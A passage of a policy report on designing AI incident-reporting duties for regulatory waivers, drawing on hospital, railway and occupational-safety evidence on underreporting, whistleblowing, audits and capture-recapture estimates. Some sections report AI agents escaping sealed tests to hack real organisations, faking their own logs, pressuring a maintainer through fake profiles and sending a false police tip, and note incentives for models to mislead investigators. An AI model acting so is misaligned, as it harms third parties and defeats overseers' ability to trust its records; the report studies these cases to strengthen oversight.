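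That is another reason for an agency not to rank developers by how many incidents they report. The differences in Edmondson's study were also between units, not whole hospitals, so even if a chief executive sincerely promises openness, the agency can't infer much about how a particular team leader will react.

### Why doctors and nurses stay silent

*Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors* (Aljabari and Kadhim, 2021) reviews 30 studies of hospital staff, most of them surveys of nurses. The table shows how many studies found each barrier significant, with an invented equivalent from the prescription company.

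| Barrier | Studies, out of 30 | What it might look like at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of consequences | 19 | The engineer expects blame for endangering the waiver |
| No feedback, or only criticism | 8 | The last report went to the lawyers and nobody heard of it again |
| Work climate | 8 | Managers ask who made the error before asking how it happened |
| Doubt about what counts, or why it matters | 6 | A pharmacist caught the wrong drug, so the engineer sees nothing to report |
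| Lack of time | 5 | The form takes an hour on the day of a software release |

Fear is the most common barrier to reporting, but removing it would leave several others in place. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* counted 748 mentions of barriers in 110 articles. Of those mentions, 161 concerned fear of adverse consequences and another 110 concerned the reporting process.

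How much fear of blame appears to matter also depends on how researchers ask about it. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* surveyed 232 nurses who had failed to report their own contact with patients' blood or other body fluids. About 45 percent said fear of blame had influenced them very much or extremely. But when the nurses had to choose one main reason, slightly more chose a long or complicated process than fear of blame, and neither reason reached 14 percent. Over half said a no-blame policy, a confidential channel or feedback on their reports would help.

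Staff may also resent having to enter information their employer already has. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, describes focus groups with 52 staff at a mental health and community care provider. They named time as the biggest barrier to reporting and complained of copying information from other systems. Many believed that reports existed mainly to find someone to blame. An AI company can fairly easily avoid the copying by having its software fill in the time, the model version and the relevant logs, so that the engineer only has to describe what looked wrong.

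Doubt about what to report is harder to remove. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 more recent studies covering 3,782 nurses. In one Jordanian study, 47 percent of nurses were not confident about what counted as a medication error. In another study, 52 percent thought they needed to report an error only if it was serious. Some nurses saw near misses as a routine part of the job. Engineers who fix a dozen bugs a day could easily come to see a failed allergy check the same way.

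An AI agency shouldn't rely on a staff survey, even if everybody in it promises to speak up. In one of the studies, 84 percent of nurses said they would not hide an error out of self-interest. In another, about seven in ten nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. These were different nurses in different hospitals, so the figures don't prove that people broke their word.

All this evidence comes from asking people about their own silence, which they may not understand or may prefer to excuse. Most of it also comes from outside the United States, and Aljabari and Kadhim found that fear was less prominent in American studies, where work climate was the most common barrier. The reviews are a good guide to what a company should ask its engineers about, but they don't show how many more reports it would get by removing any one barrier.

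### Just culture, and who applies it

Safety specialists usually address the fear of blame with an approach called "just culture". A widely used version, popularised by the American safety consultant David Marx, sorts conduct into three kinds.

- Human error is a slip or lapse that the person did not intend. The employer supports the person and looks for a way to make the slip less likely.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person no longer notices or believes to be justified. The employer coaches the person and removes the reasons for taking the shortcut.
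- Reckless behaviour is a choice to ignore a substantial risk that the person recognises and cannot justify. The employer may punish it.

At the prescription company, an engineer who types the wrong value into a configuration file has made an error. An engineer who skips the slow allergy test before Friday releases, as the whole team does, has a risky habit. An engineer who knows that an update will send some patients the wrong drug, and releases it anyway to meet a deadline, is reckless. The outcome should not affect the classification, because if a patient dies after a Friday release, the engineer has done the same thing as on every earlier Friday.

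Managers can also ask whether another engineer with the same training and deadline would have done the same thing. If so, dismissing this engineer will not prevent it from happening again.

Smit and Peddle recommend just culture and cite evidence that it increases reporting. But the 16 studies they reviewed are surveys and interviews, and none tests what happens when a hospital adopts the policy.

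The sharper criticism concerns who decides what counts as reckless. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argues that recklessness is a judgment people make about an act, not a fact they discover, so it matters most who has the power to judge. In the Friday case, the person sorting habit from recklessness may be the manager who set the deadline and knew that the team was skipping the test. Calling the engineer reckless would clear that manager of blame. A just culture policy will not do much to reassure an engineer who foresees this.

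This is a reason to change who applies the distinction, but the distinction is still needed. If a company could never discipline anyone, it would have to keep an engineer who knowingly endangered patients. A panel with one member elected by staff and another from outside the company could classify the employee's conduct and consider the manager's at the same time.

### Railways that gave up some power to punish

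Some American railways have promised not to discipline workers who report close calls, the industry's name for near misses and unsafe conditions. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, began the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007.

A train driver who exceeds a speed limit without causing an accident can send a report to NASA. NASA may phone the driver for more information, and it removes identifying details from the report. It waits at least 30 days before passing the report on, which makes it harder for managers to work out who sent it. A team of workers, managers and usually an FRA inspector then looks for the causes and recommends repairs.

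*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) lists regulatory waivers among the things the system needs. Without these waivers, federal rules would require railways to revoke drivers' certificates for some of the violations that drivers report. An AI agency should check for similar rules, such as a professional code that would force the prescription company to report its own pharmacist to a licensing board.

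The first full evaluation, *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019), was a 12-year study of four pilot sites. Derailments fell at three sites, injuries at one and disciplinary hearings at two, while safety culture improved at all four. At one site, derailments involving human error fell by 41 percent. At another, derailments were 30 percent lower in periods when workers used the system heavily.

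The system may not explain all of the improvement. The railways had chosen to join, and managers willing to give up disciplining workers may have been improving safety in other ways. Workers may also have filed more reports when everyone was paying more attention to safety. Multer and colleagues later found that participating railways had lower accident rates than others in some comparisons, but not consistently over time, and the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

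They also found that most railways tracked their corrective actions only informally. Of 232 such actions, about 71 percent changed procedures, training, signs or messages, and only about 16 percent changed equipment or other engineering. Some senior managers questioned the programme's value, and one railway left it after its leadership changed. Workers who never see a problem fixed have little reason to report again, and hospital staff describe the same lack of feedback.

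Metro-North, a passenger railway in the New York area, did better by putting one manager in charge of the programme. The manager published the report data for all employees and introduced confidential interviews conducted by union representatives, which could turn a one-sentence report into a full analysis of the risk. Reporting rose above its pre-pandemic level. This is one railway with no comparison group, but an AI company could copy the arrangement at little cost.

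Employees take longer to trust a reporting system than a short trial allows. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a 12-month pilot at three terminals of a large freight railway. The review teams reported that workers doubted the system would keep their reports confidential or protect them from discipline. Many reports contained too little detail to analyse easily. The railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers may have expected this one to end too. The evidence of distrust is second-hand, because the evaluators spoke to the teams and safety managers, not to a sample of workers. Still, an engineer who hears that protection lasts only as long as a two-year waiver has good reason to wonder what will happen when the waiver expires.

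### Why the large freight railways stayed out

All the large freight railways promised to join C3RS in March 2023, a month after a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. By August they had stalled over discipline. Fortune (2023) reported that their trade association wanted railways to be able to discipline workers who reported the same violation more than once in five years, and cited a similar limit in aviation. Its head, Ian Jefferies, said that most if not all close calls happened because employees had not followed safety rules. A union official replied that firing more workers would not solve all of the industry's safety problems.

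Two large railways, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, had joined the early pilots and left. They objected to the limits on discipline, according to Trains' *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, an opinion article in favour of the programme. Norfolk Southern agreed in January 2024 to a trial at three locations, and the Federal Railroad Administration said it would protect workers from company discipline. CBS News found that two and a half years after the derailment, only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started even partial trials. The railways called the programme cumbersome and no better than their own processes. Unions told Fortune (2024) that workers avoided the railways' own hotlines because they feared retribution.

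The five-year rule would deter reporting by the people whose work exposes them most often to the same hazard. The engineer in charge of the allergy check might report it failing six times in a year because the check is bad. The railways are right to take repeated violations seriously, since a driver who keeps exceeding the speed limit may need retraining or a different job, whatever the driver reports. But an employer could act on other evidence that the engineer was reckless without treating a second report as an offence.

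An AI agency can also offer developers a waiver they want, which gives them a reason to agree to give up disciplinary power. The FRA asked railways to give up that power voluntarily and offered them little that they wanted. Congress may settle the rail dispute by making participation mandatory. *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder* describes a 2026 bill that would require the large freight railways and Amtrak to take part for two years.

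C3RS would need changes to work for AI incidents. NASA's 30-day wait is too long for a 72-hour deadline, and even its special warnings about urgent hazards can take up to five days. Multer and colleagues also found confidentiality harder to protect at small railways. At the prescription company, only one engineer read the logs that afternoon, so the team leader would know who made the report even with the name removed. A confidential channel could still help with near misses that many people saw. For urgent incidents, the engineer needs protection that still applies when everyone knows who made the report.

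### Whistleblower law and the OpenAI dismissals

California's SB 53 bars the most advanced AI developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them when they report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. They must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's AI safety provisions. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

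These protections would not help the prescription engineer. The company probably doesn't build frontier models, and two nights in hospital is not a catastrophe. Broader laws protect workers in any industry who report illegal conduct, and Europe's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But a waiver can weaken these protections. If the government has lifted the rule that a doctor must sign each renewal, an engineer who reports an unsigned renewal is not reporting a violation of that rule. The waiver could therefore remove protection from the company's staff, unless the agreement protects reports of harm even when no law was broken.

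OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a breach of trust and gave no further details.

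The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also fear that what OpenAI has said about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

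Outsiders can't tell who is right from what either side has published. Developers have secrets that employees shouldn't pass on, including customers' data and unfixed weaknesses, but an employer can also use such secrets as a pretext for dismissal. Neither account mentions a waiver, so the case is not evidence that regulatory relief leads companies to dismiss people. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows only that three people lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, at least one of them over contact with an outside investigator, may decide to say less to the next investigator.

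California's law might not have settled the dispute either, because its list of protected recipients does not include independent evaluators such as METR. It is safest to decide before an investigation starts what staff may tell the investigator.

### What the agreement should require

The prescription waiver could include these terms:

- Any employee or contractor may report an event to the agency directly, and may answer questions from an investigator whom the agency or the developer has appointed. No confidentiality agreement limits this right. The developer may require secure channels for patient data, trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses.
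- The developer shall not dismiss, demote, sue or otherwise penalise anyone for a report made in good faith, even if the event was not reportable or broke no rule.
- The developer may discipline recklessness or concealment, using evidence other than the person's own report. A panel with one member elected by staff and one from outside the company shall classify the conduct first.
- If the developer dismisses or demotes someone within a year of a report, it must prove that it would have done so anyway.
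- The developer shall give staff paid time to report, acknowledge each report within three days, and explain within 30 days what it has done.
- Protection for a report continues after the waiver ends.

The first term includes contractors because the people who notice a failure may not be employees. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, technicians and airport staff. The prescription company might need only one form, but the support worker who takes a pharmacist's call should know where to find it.

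Even if an engineer reports a failure to the agency first, the company still has to file its own report within 72 hours of the engineer's discovery. The engineer should therefore tell the company too, unless doing so would put the engineer at risk or help someone destroy evidence. An engineer who reports late should keep the protection against retaliation, because otherwise those who hesitate at first will have a reason never to report.

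An agency can put these promises into a waiver, but it may not be able to give staff the right to sue over them. A legislature can create that right. If staff don't have it, the agreement could send disputes to an independent arbitrator and require the developer to accept the result.

Some employees will abuse the terms. A worker who expects to be fired for poor performance could file a trivial report to gain a year's protection. A company that recorded the poor performance before the report should be able to prove its case, though it will have to pay lawyers. In the earlier example, one timely report was worth about $12 million to the company, enough to pay for many such disputes. A developer with a small waiver would gain less relative to its legal costs, so the agency could offer it a cheaper procedure, such as a single outside arbitrator instead of the panel.

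## Check for incidents that were not reported

Suppose the prescription company files 12 reports in the first year of its waiver and 30 in the second. The software may have got worse, or the company may have renewed two and a half times as many prescriptions at the same error rate. Or its engineers, who now have some protection, may have started to report errors they used to keep to themselves. The agency can't tell from the count alone whether it should worry about the software or be pleased that engineers are reporting more errors.

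Hospitals also have trouble interpreting incident counts, because more reports of one type of event could mean more events or better reporting. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), ten of 34 hospital administrators said their data could be hard to interpret for this reason. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in public databases of AI incidents, where counts depend on how often AI does harm, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm.

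Dividing the number of reports by the number of renewals adjusts for changes in use. To tell whether a higher rate reflects more errors or more candid reporting, someone has to learn about incidents from a source other than the company's reports.

An organization that reports no incidents may still have had some. *Trust but verify* compared the complications that six circumcision clinics in Zimbabwe had recorded with the rates that researchers observed directly. Only one clinic's forms were consistent with one another, and they recorded no complications in three months. From the observed rates, the researchers estimated that the six clinics could have missed about 3,400 complications in three years, with a plausible range of about 1,500 to 8,000.

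### How hospitals measured the gap

The inspector general's investigators started with a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, instead of with incident reports. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and physicians read the 420 cases that raised suspicion. The physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Investigators then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained the event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14 percent.

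All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system. Staff had reported every fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A manager who relied on the reports would have worried about falls and overlooked catheters. Even among the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, staff had reported only two.

The true capture rate may have been somewhat higher than 14 percent. Investigators asked about the events two years later, and some hospitals may have withheld reports to keep them confidential. The physicians also counted unpreventable harm, which a doctor might reasonably think was not an incident.

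The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) identifies 299 harmful events in this sample. Hospitals provided information on 266 of them. Of the 266, they had captured 94 (35 percent) and missed 49 percent, and the status of the other 16 percent was unclear.

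The inspector general sees signs of improvement, but the later study also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records had flagged 54 percent of the captured events, and real-time monitoring had flagged 40 percent. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from hospitals looking for harm rather than from staff becoming more willing to report it. This is somewhat encouraging for an AI agency, because a waiver can require a company to look for harm.

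Reading every patient's record in full is slow. Reviewers can work faster with a *trigger tool*, a list of signs to look for first, such as an antidote, an abnormal laboratory result or a sudden order to stop a drug. A trigger doesn't prove harm, so reviewers who find one read further, and a physician makes the final decision.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the trigger tool with hospitals' own reporting systems and with software that searches billing codes for signs of harm, using 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. Of the 393 harmful events found by the three methods together, the trigger tool found 354, the billing-code software 35 and the reporting systems four.

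Classen and colleagues chose hospitals with unusually strong safety programmes, so a lack of interest in safety probably does not explain why there were only four reports. At one hospital, they also checked the methods against everything known about the patients. The trigger tool identified 95 percent of the patients who suffered harm, and the reporting system identified none. The hospitals were large referral centres with complicated patients, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

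### Events people hide and events they do not recognise

Low capture rates in hospitals seem to result mostly from staff not recognizing events as reportable, rather than from concealment. In the 2012 study, administrators said staff probably had not thought 62 percent of all the events were reportable, because nobody had made an obvious mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened so often that staff had stopped noticing. Another 25 percent were of a type that staff usually reported, and reporting all of them would have raised the capture rate from 14 to 38 percent. Administrators suspected that staff had been too busy to report these events or had assumed a colleague would.

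These are the administrators' guesses about other people's motives, and an administrator has little reason to tell a federal investigator that staff hid something. Still, none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of the events that staff had to report, so it is plausible that staff were honestly confused about what to report.

The later study found much the same. Staff did not count 46 percent of the missed events as harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* adds that in about 20 percent of cases, staff could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease. They said their systems should have caught the event in only 8 percent of cases.

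The inspector general also checked whether hospitals passed on events they already knew about. Of the 94 events in the later study that hospitals had captured, 15 met the criteria for a mandatory report to federal or state authorities, and the hospitals had reported five of them. Two of the events they had not reported to the states had contributed to a patient's death.

Here the hospitals couldn't say they had never noticed the event, though they could still have misread the rule. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspector general's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events are too few for a reliable percentage, and the earlier sample can't add to them. State rules required reports of 35 events in that sample, and hospitals reported only three events. They had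 never identified most of the 35, so the gap was mainly a failure to notice harm.

An auditor who finds an unreported error at the prescription company should find out who knew about it and what they did. If no monitor flagged the error, the company needs better monitoring. If an engineer opened the alert and recorded the error as a known limitation, the company probably needs a clearer definition or better training. If a manager wrote that the report should wait until after the renewal, the company hid the error. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the alerts and messages as well as the system's logs.

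### Estimating what nobody found

An auditor can't find an event that left no trace in the records. Statisticians can sometimes use a method called *capture-recapture*, which biologists developed for counting animals, to estimate how many such events there are. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them and catches some more. If 40 percent of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40 percent of all the fish.

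Suppose the prescription company reports 40 events in a year, and hospitals, pharmacists and patients bring the agency 30. The agency compares the lists and finds 12 events on both. The company has thus reported 12 of the 30 events that outsiders found, or 40 percent. If it reported the same share of all events, its 40 reports are 40 percent of the total, which is therefore about 100:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

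The two lists together contain 58 different events, so about 42 are missing from both. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 65 to 135.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) checks the method against a fuller count of deaths in Norway, where employers must report fatal work accidents to the labour inspectorate. For 2000 to 2003, the inspectorate had registered 171 deaths in the industries studied, the national register of causes of death had 141, and 98 were in both. The formula gives a total of 246. When the researchers added two registers of compensation claims and counted every death that appeared in any of the four, they also got 246.

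The match slightly overstates the estimate's accuracy, because some deaths may have been missing from all four registers and a different pair of registers gave an estimate of 265. But the inspectorate had only about 70 percent of the known cases, even though deaths at work are conspicuous and the law required them to be reported.

The same formula fails badly on figures from Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*. Reviewers read 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals and found 498 harmful events. Staff had reported ten of these and patients had raised nine in complaints or claims, with one event in both groups, so only 18 appeared in either source. The formula would estimate 10 × 9 ÷ 1 = 90 events, less than a fifth of the number the reviewers found. With only one match, chance could explain much of the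 error. An agency with so few matches shouldn't publish an estimate.

### When the two lists are not independent

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. This assumption will often be false for AI incidents, because an error that puts a patient in hospital is more likely to reach both the company and the agency than one that causes a headache.

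Suppose there were actually 350 events. Fifty were easy to notice. The company reported 24 of these and outsiders found 25, with 12 in both groups. The other 300 were hard to notice. The company reported 16 of them and outsiders found five, with none in common. The agency sees the same figures as before, 40 reports, 30 outside discoveries and 12 matches, and again estimates 100 events. It believes the company reported 40 percent of the events, when the true share was about 11 percent.

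Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the company doesn't report events because a hospital has already complained about them, the lists overlap too little and the estimated total is too large. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, since two alone can't show whether they depend on each other. The agency could add an auditor's findings as a third list. It could also estimate conspicuous and quiet events separately, though it may have too few of either to do so.

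When two lists clearly depend on each other, it is better to merge them. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two closely connected official death records before comparing them with church records. An AI agency that publishes incident summaries will need to do something similar, because an error that a hospital finds only by reading a summary of the company's report doesn't belong on the independent list.

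Poor record-keeping can have the same effect as dependence. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) warns that if a database keeps only the first source for each event, the sources will seem to overlap less than they really did. In Classen and colleagues' study, the three methods' totals add up to exactly the number of events found, so either no two methods found the same event or the study credited each event to only one method. An agency should record everyone who reported an event and when, even if later reports add nothing new.

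The agency must also recognise when two reports describe the same event. A hospital may report an allergic reaction on 3 May, while the company reports the same event as a failed check in a software release. If the agency misses half of the 12 matches, its estimate doubles to 200.

Public databases don't solve this problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The two define incidents slightly differently, and some entries combine several events into one story. Both draw heavily on the news, and *Whose Risks Count?* cautions that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking developers, so a small prescription company might never appear in either.

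For an AI waiver, the most likely bias makes the estimate too low. If the estimate is 100 events, the agency should therefore conclude that there were probably at least 100, but it should not treat the figure as precise enough to justify a penalty.

### AI incidents that surfaced late

Developers took a long time to detect or disclose several of 2026's AI incidents. An agency needs to know whether detection or disclosure was slow, because better monitoring would speed up only detection.

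After OpenAI admitted that its agents had breached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the search found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models broke into real organisations after reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. In its September assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents.

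Anthropic published the first three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. If nobody had noticed anything before the search, the incidents were detected slowly but disclosed quickly. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the security firm involved, had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, whether they had kept network logs, and who was supposed to read them. The office complained that Anthropic's first reply had not answered the question.

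In a separate case, the disclosure came from an outsider. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said that agents running on an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

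The false tip to the Philadelphia police has the clearest timeline. Hoefer notes that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of that delay, however, came before Anthropic detected the tip in late September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the notice to the police to 7 October. The police had little reason to suspect the tip. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes one line, "I may have information regarding this case", which any member of the public could have written.

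| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three cyber-test incidents | About three months for the earliest | At most about nine days, if nobody had noticed earlier |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | About two months | One to two weeks |
| Anthropic's visa applications | Unclear | Unclear; the model filed them in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October |
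| OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | A month |
| Gemini's breach of three companies | Unclear | Nearly two months |

The last two rows are based on Fischer and Presta, who add that Google told the public about the Gemini breaches only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The gaps in the table are also a problem. For the visa applications, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic found the May submissions in May or in September. The prescription waiver avoids this problem by requiring every report to include the date of discovery.

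The table also includes only cases that came to light. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The developers seem to have found these incidents because they started looking, so a developer with no known breakouts before July 2026 may not have searched for them.

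### Logs and traceable agents

The agreement should specify which records the company must keep and for how long, so that it can still search them for unreported incidents. These should include the system's inputs and outputs, the permissions it held, its network traffic, and every alert and how staff responded. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October calls for preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs. In the Hugging Face breach, agents faked parts of their own logs, so a copy should go to a system that neither the agents nor the team running them can change.

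The auditor also shouldn't accept an agent's account of its own behaviour. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to minimise this.

GovAI calls for more reliable *agent attribution*, a way to tell whose agent took an action. An agent could carry an identifier whenever it fills in a form or connects to another computer, which would have let the police look up who sent the tip. An agent that breaks out may drop its identifier or copy somebody else's, so the developer also needs records of outgoing traffic to match against complaints.

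Logs help less when a different company runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, usually can't see how people use it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover every company involved in deploying a system. If the prescription company builds its service on a downloaded model, it must keep the logs itself, because the developer won't have them.

### Audits that look for missing reports

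Six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under the accord they signed with the White House in September. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, and the deadline doesn't settle what the auditors will examine. An auditor could confirm that a company has a reporting procedure, as all 189 hospitals in the 2012 study did, without checking whether the company reported what happened.

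Auditors for the prescription waiver should search for incidents and compare what they find with the reports. A small random sample isn't enough, because serious failures are rare. If Anthropic's three incidents were scattered among 141,000 test runs, an auditor who read 1,000 random runs would probably have missed all three.

A trigger tool, which flags records for an auditor to review, would help find unreported failures. For prescriptions, the triggers could be a pharmacist cancelling a renewal, a doctor changing the dose within a week, or a patient calling the support line twice in a day. Suppose the service makes two million renewals a year and 100 of them are serious failures. The triggers flag 5,000 renewals, including 90 of the failures. An auditor who reads 1,000 of the flagged records at random would find about 18 failures. If the company had reported seven of those, its capture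 rate would be about 39 percent. Software could do the first reading, as long as the auditor tests it on records with known errors.

Such an audit also changes whether the company would choose to hide an incident. The audit has an 18 percent chance of finding any given failure, which raises a hidden incident's chance of discovery in the earlier example from 20 percent to about 34 percent. The expected cost of hiding it rises from $20.2 million to about $34.7 million, which is more than the $33 million cost of reporting it, even when an honest report has a 30 percent chance of ending the waiver.

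The audit matters even more for near misses. In the earlier example, it raises the chance that the near miss is discovered from 2 percent to nearly 20 percent. The company would then report it unless reporting had almost a 20 percent chance of ending the waiver, up from about 1.9 percent without the audit. Hospitals and journalists mostly find conspicuous failures, but an auditor with good triggers can also find less obvious ones. These gains disappear if the company can edit the logs or knows in advance which records the auditor will read.

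The agency could also plant errors. It might enter a fictitious patient with a recorded allergy, block the prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, and see whether the company reports the failed check. If the company reports 13 of 20 planted failures, the agency has measured the company's capture rate without assuming that two lists are independent. The company must not be able to recognise the fictitious patients, and there should be few enough of them not to waste its engineers' time.

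An auditor whom the company picks and pays may be reluctant to find problems. The agency should choose the auditor and bill the company. It should also make public any other business the auditor does with the company, in line with Matias and Zhang's call for strong standards on conflicts of interest.

### A channel for people outside the company

In the Dutch study, patients' complaints and claims revealed eight harmful events that staff had not reported. Eight is a small share of the 498 harmful events in the study, but staff had reported only ten. Patients and staff also noticed different things, since the events staff reported were easier to prevent on average.

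People can complain only about harm they know of. TechTarget reports that hospitals had told patients about only around a third of the harmful events in the inspector general's later study. The prescription waiver already requires the company to tell anyone injured, and it should also require the company to print the agency's address and a renewal number on every label. A pharmacist who catches a wrong drug could then report it in a minute, and the agency could match the report to the company's logs.

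Few governments are ready to receive such complaints about AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A clause covering these checks could read:

> The developer shall keep the records listed in this agreement for three years, including a copy that neither its AI systems nor the staff who operate them can alter. Every agent shall carry an identifier that the agency can trace to the developer. Twice a year, an auditor whom the agency chooses and the developer pays shall search these records for reportable events missing from the developer's reports. For each missing event, the auditor shall state whether anyone at the developer knew of it and why nobody reported it. The agency may test the developer's monitoring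 with harmless simulated failures. Any person may report an event to the agency, and the developer shall tell its customers how.

The records will contain patients' medical details, so the auditor should see them without names wherever possible. Keeping complete logs for three years may also cost a small company more than its waiver is worth. The agency could let the company delete renewal records after six months, except for the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest in case the triggers miss something.

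### Indicators of honest reporting

Between audits, the agency can watch a few figures, all of which have faults.

| Indicator | Why it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known incidents that the agency first heard of from the developer | A low share suggests that the developer misses or withholds incidents | It rises if outsiders stop looking, or if the developer files just before a newspaper publishes |
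| Delay from event to discovery, and from discovery to report | It separates poor monitoring from reluctance to report | A search of old logs lengthens it, and hidden events have no recorded delay |
| Ratio of near misses to harmful incidents | A sudden fall may mean that staff have stopped reporting near misses | Trivial reports inflate it, and a software update can change it |
| Share of the auditor's findings that the developer had already reported | It comes closest to a capture rate | Each audit finds few events, and none that the logs omit |

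The first indicator can be misleading. For example, Google disclosed the Gemini breaches itself, but only after a reporter called. The agency should credit such an incident to the outsider.

The agency should interpret reporting delays carefully, because a thorough search makes them look worse. If a company reports nine incidents three days after they happened and then finds one from 400 days ago, its average delay rises from three days to about 43. An agency that criticised the company for this would discourage the kind of search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. The median, which stays at three days, is fairer, and the agency should list incidents from old logs separately. Outside sources are also slow. In Abraham and colleagues' data on automated vehicles, from a public incident database, the average reporting delay was 170 days. An agency that compares a company's reports with such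 a database after one quarter will find too few matches.

The ratio of near misses to harm is the weakest of the four, and the agency can use it only to compare a company with its own past. If a company's near-miss reports fall by half while its use and software stay the same, the agency should call to ask why, but the company's staff may just have fixed a faulty check.

Even the audited share is a rough estimate. If the company had reported seven of 18 audited failures, sampling error alone means its true capture rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Combining several audits would narrow that range. If audits keep finding unreported failures while the other indicators look good, the agency should rely on the audits.

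## Respond to reports, and withdraw relief for concealment

When the agency learns of an incident from the developer or an auditor, every other waiver holder will watch how it responds. If the prescription company reports the wrong renewal and loses its waiver a month later, the others will stop believing the agency's promises about honest reports. If the company hides the incident, gets caught and keeps its waiver, they will conclude that hiding is safe.

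The agency can avoid both outcomes by making two decisions separately. It can choose protections for patients based on how dangerous the system is, and decide whether the developer keeps the waiver based on what the developer did with what it knew.

| What the agency finds | What it does | Effect on the waiver |
|---|---|---|
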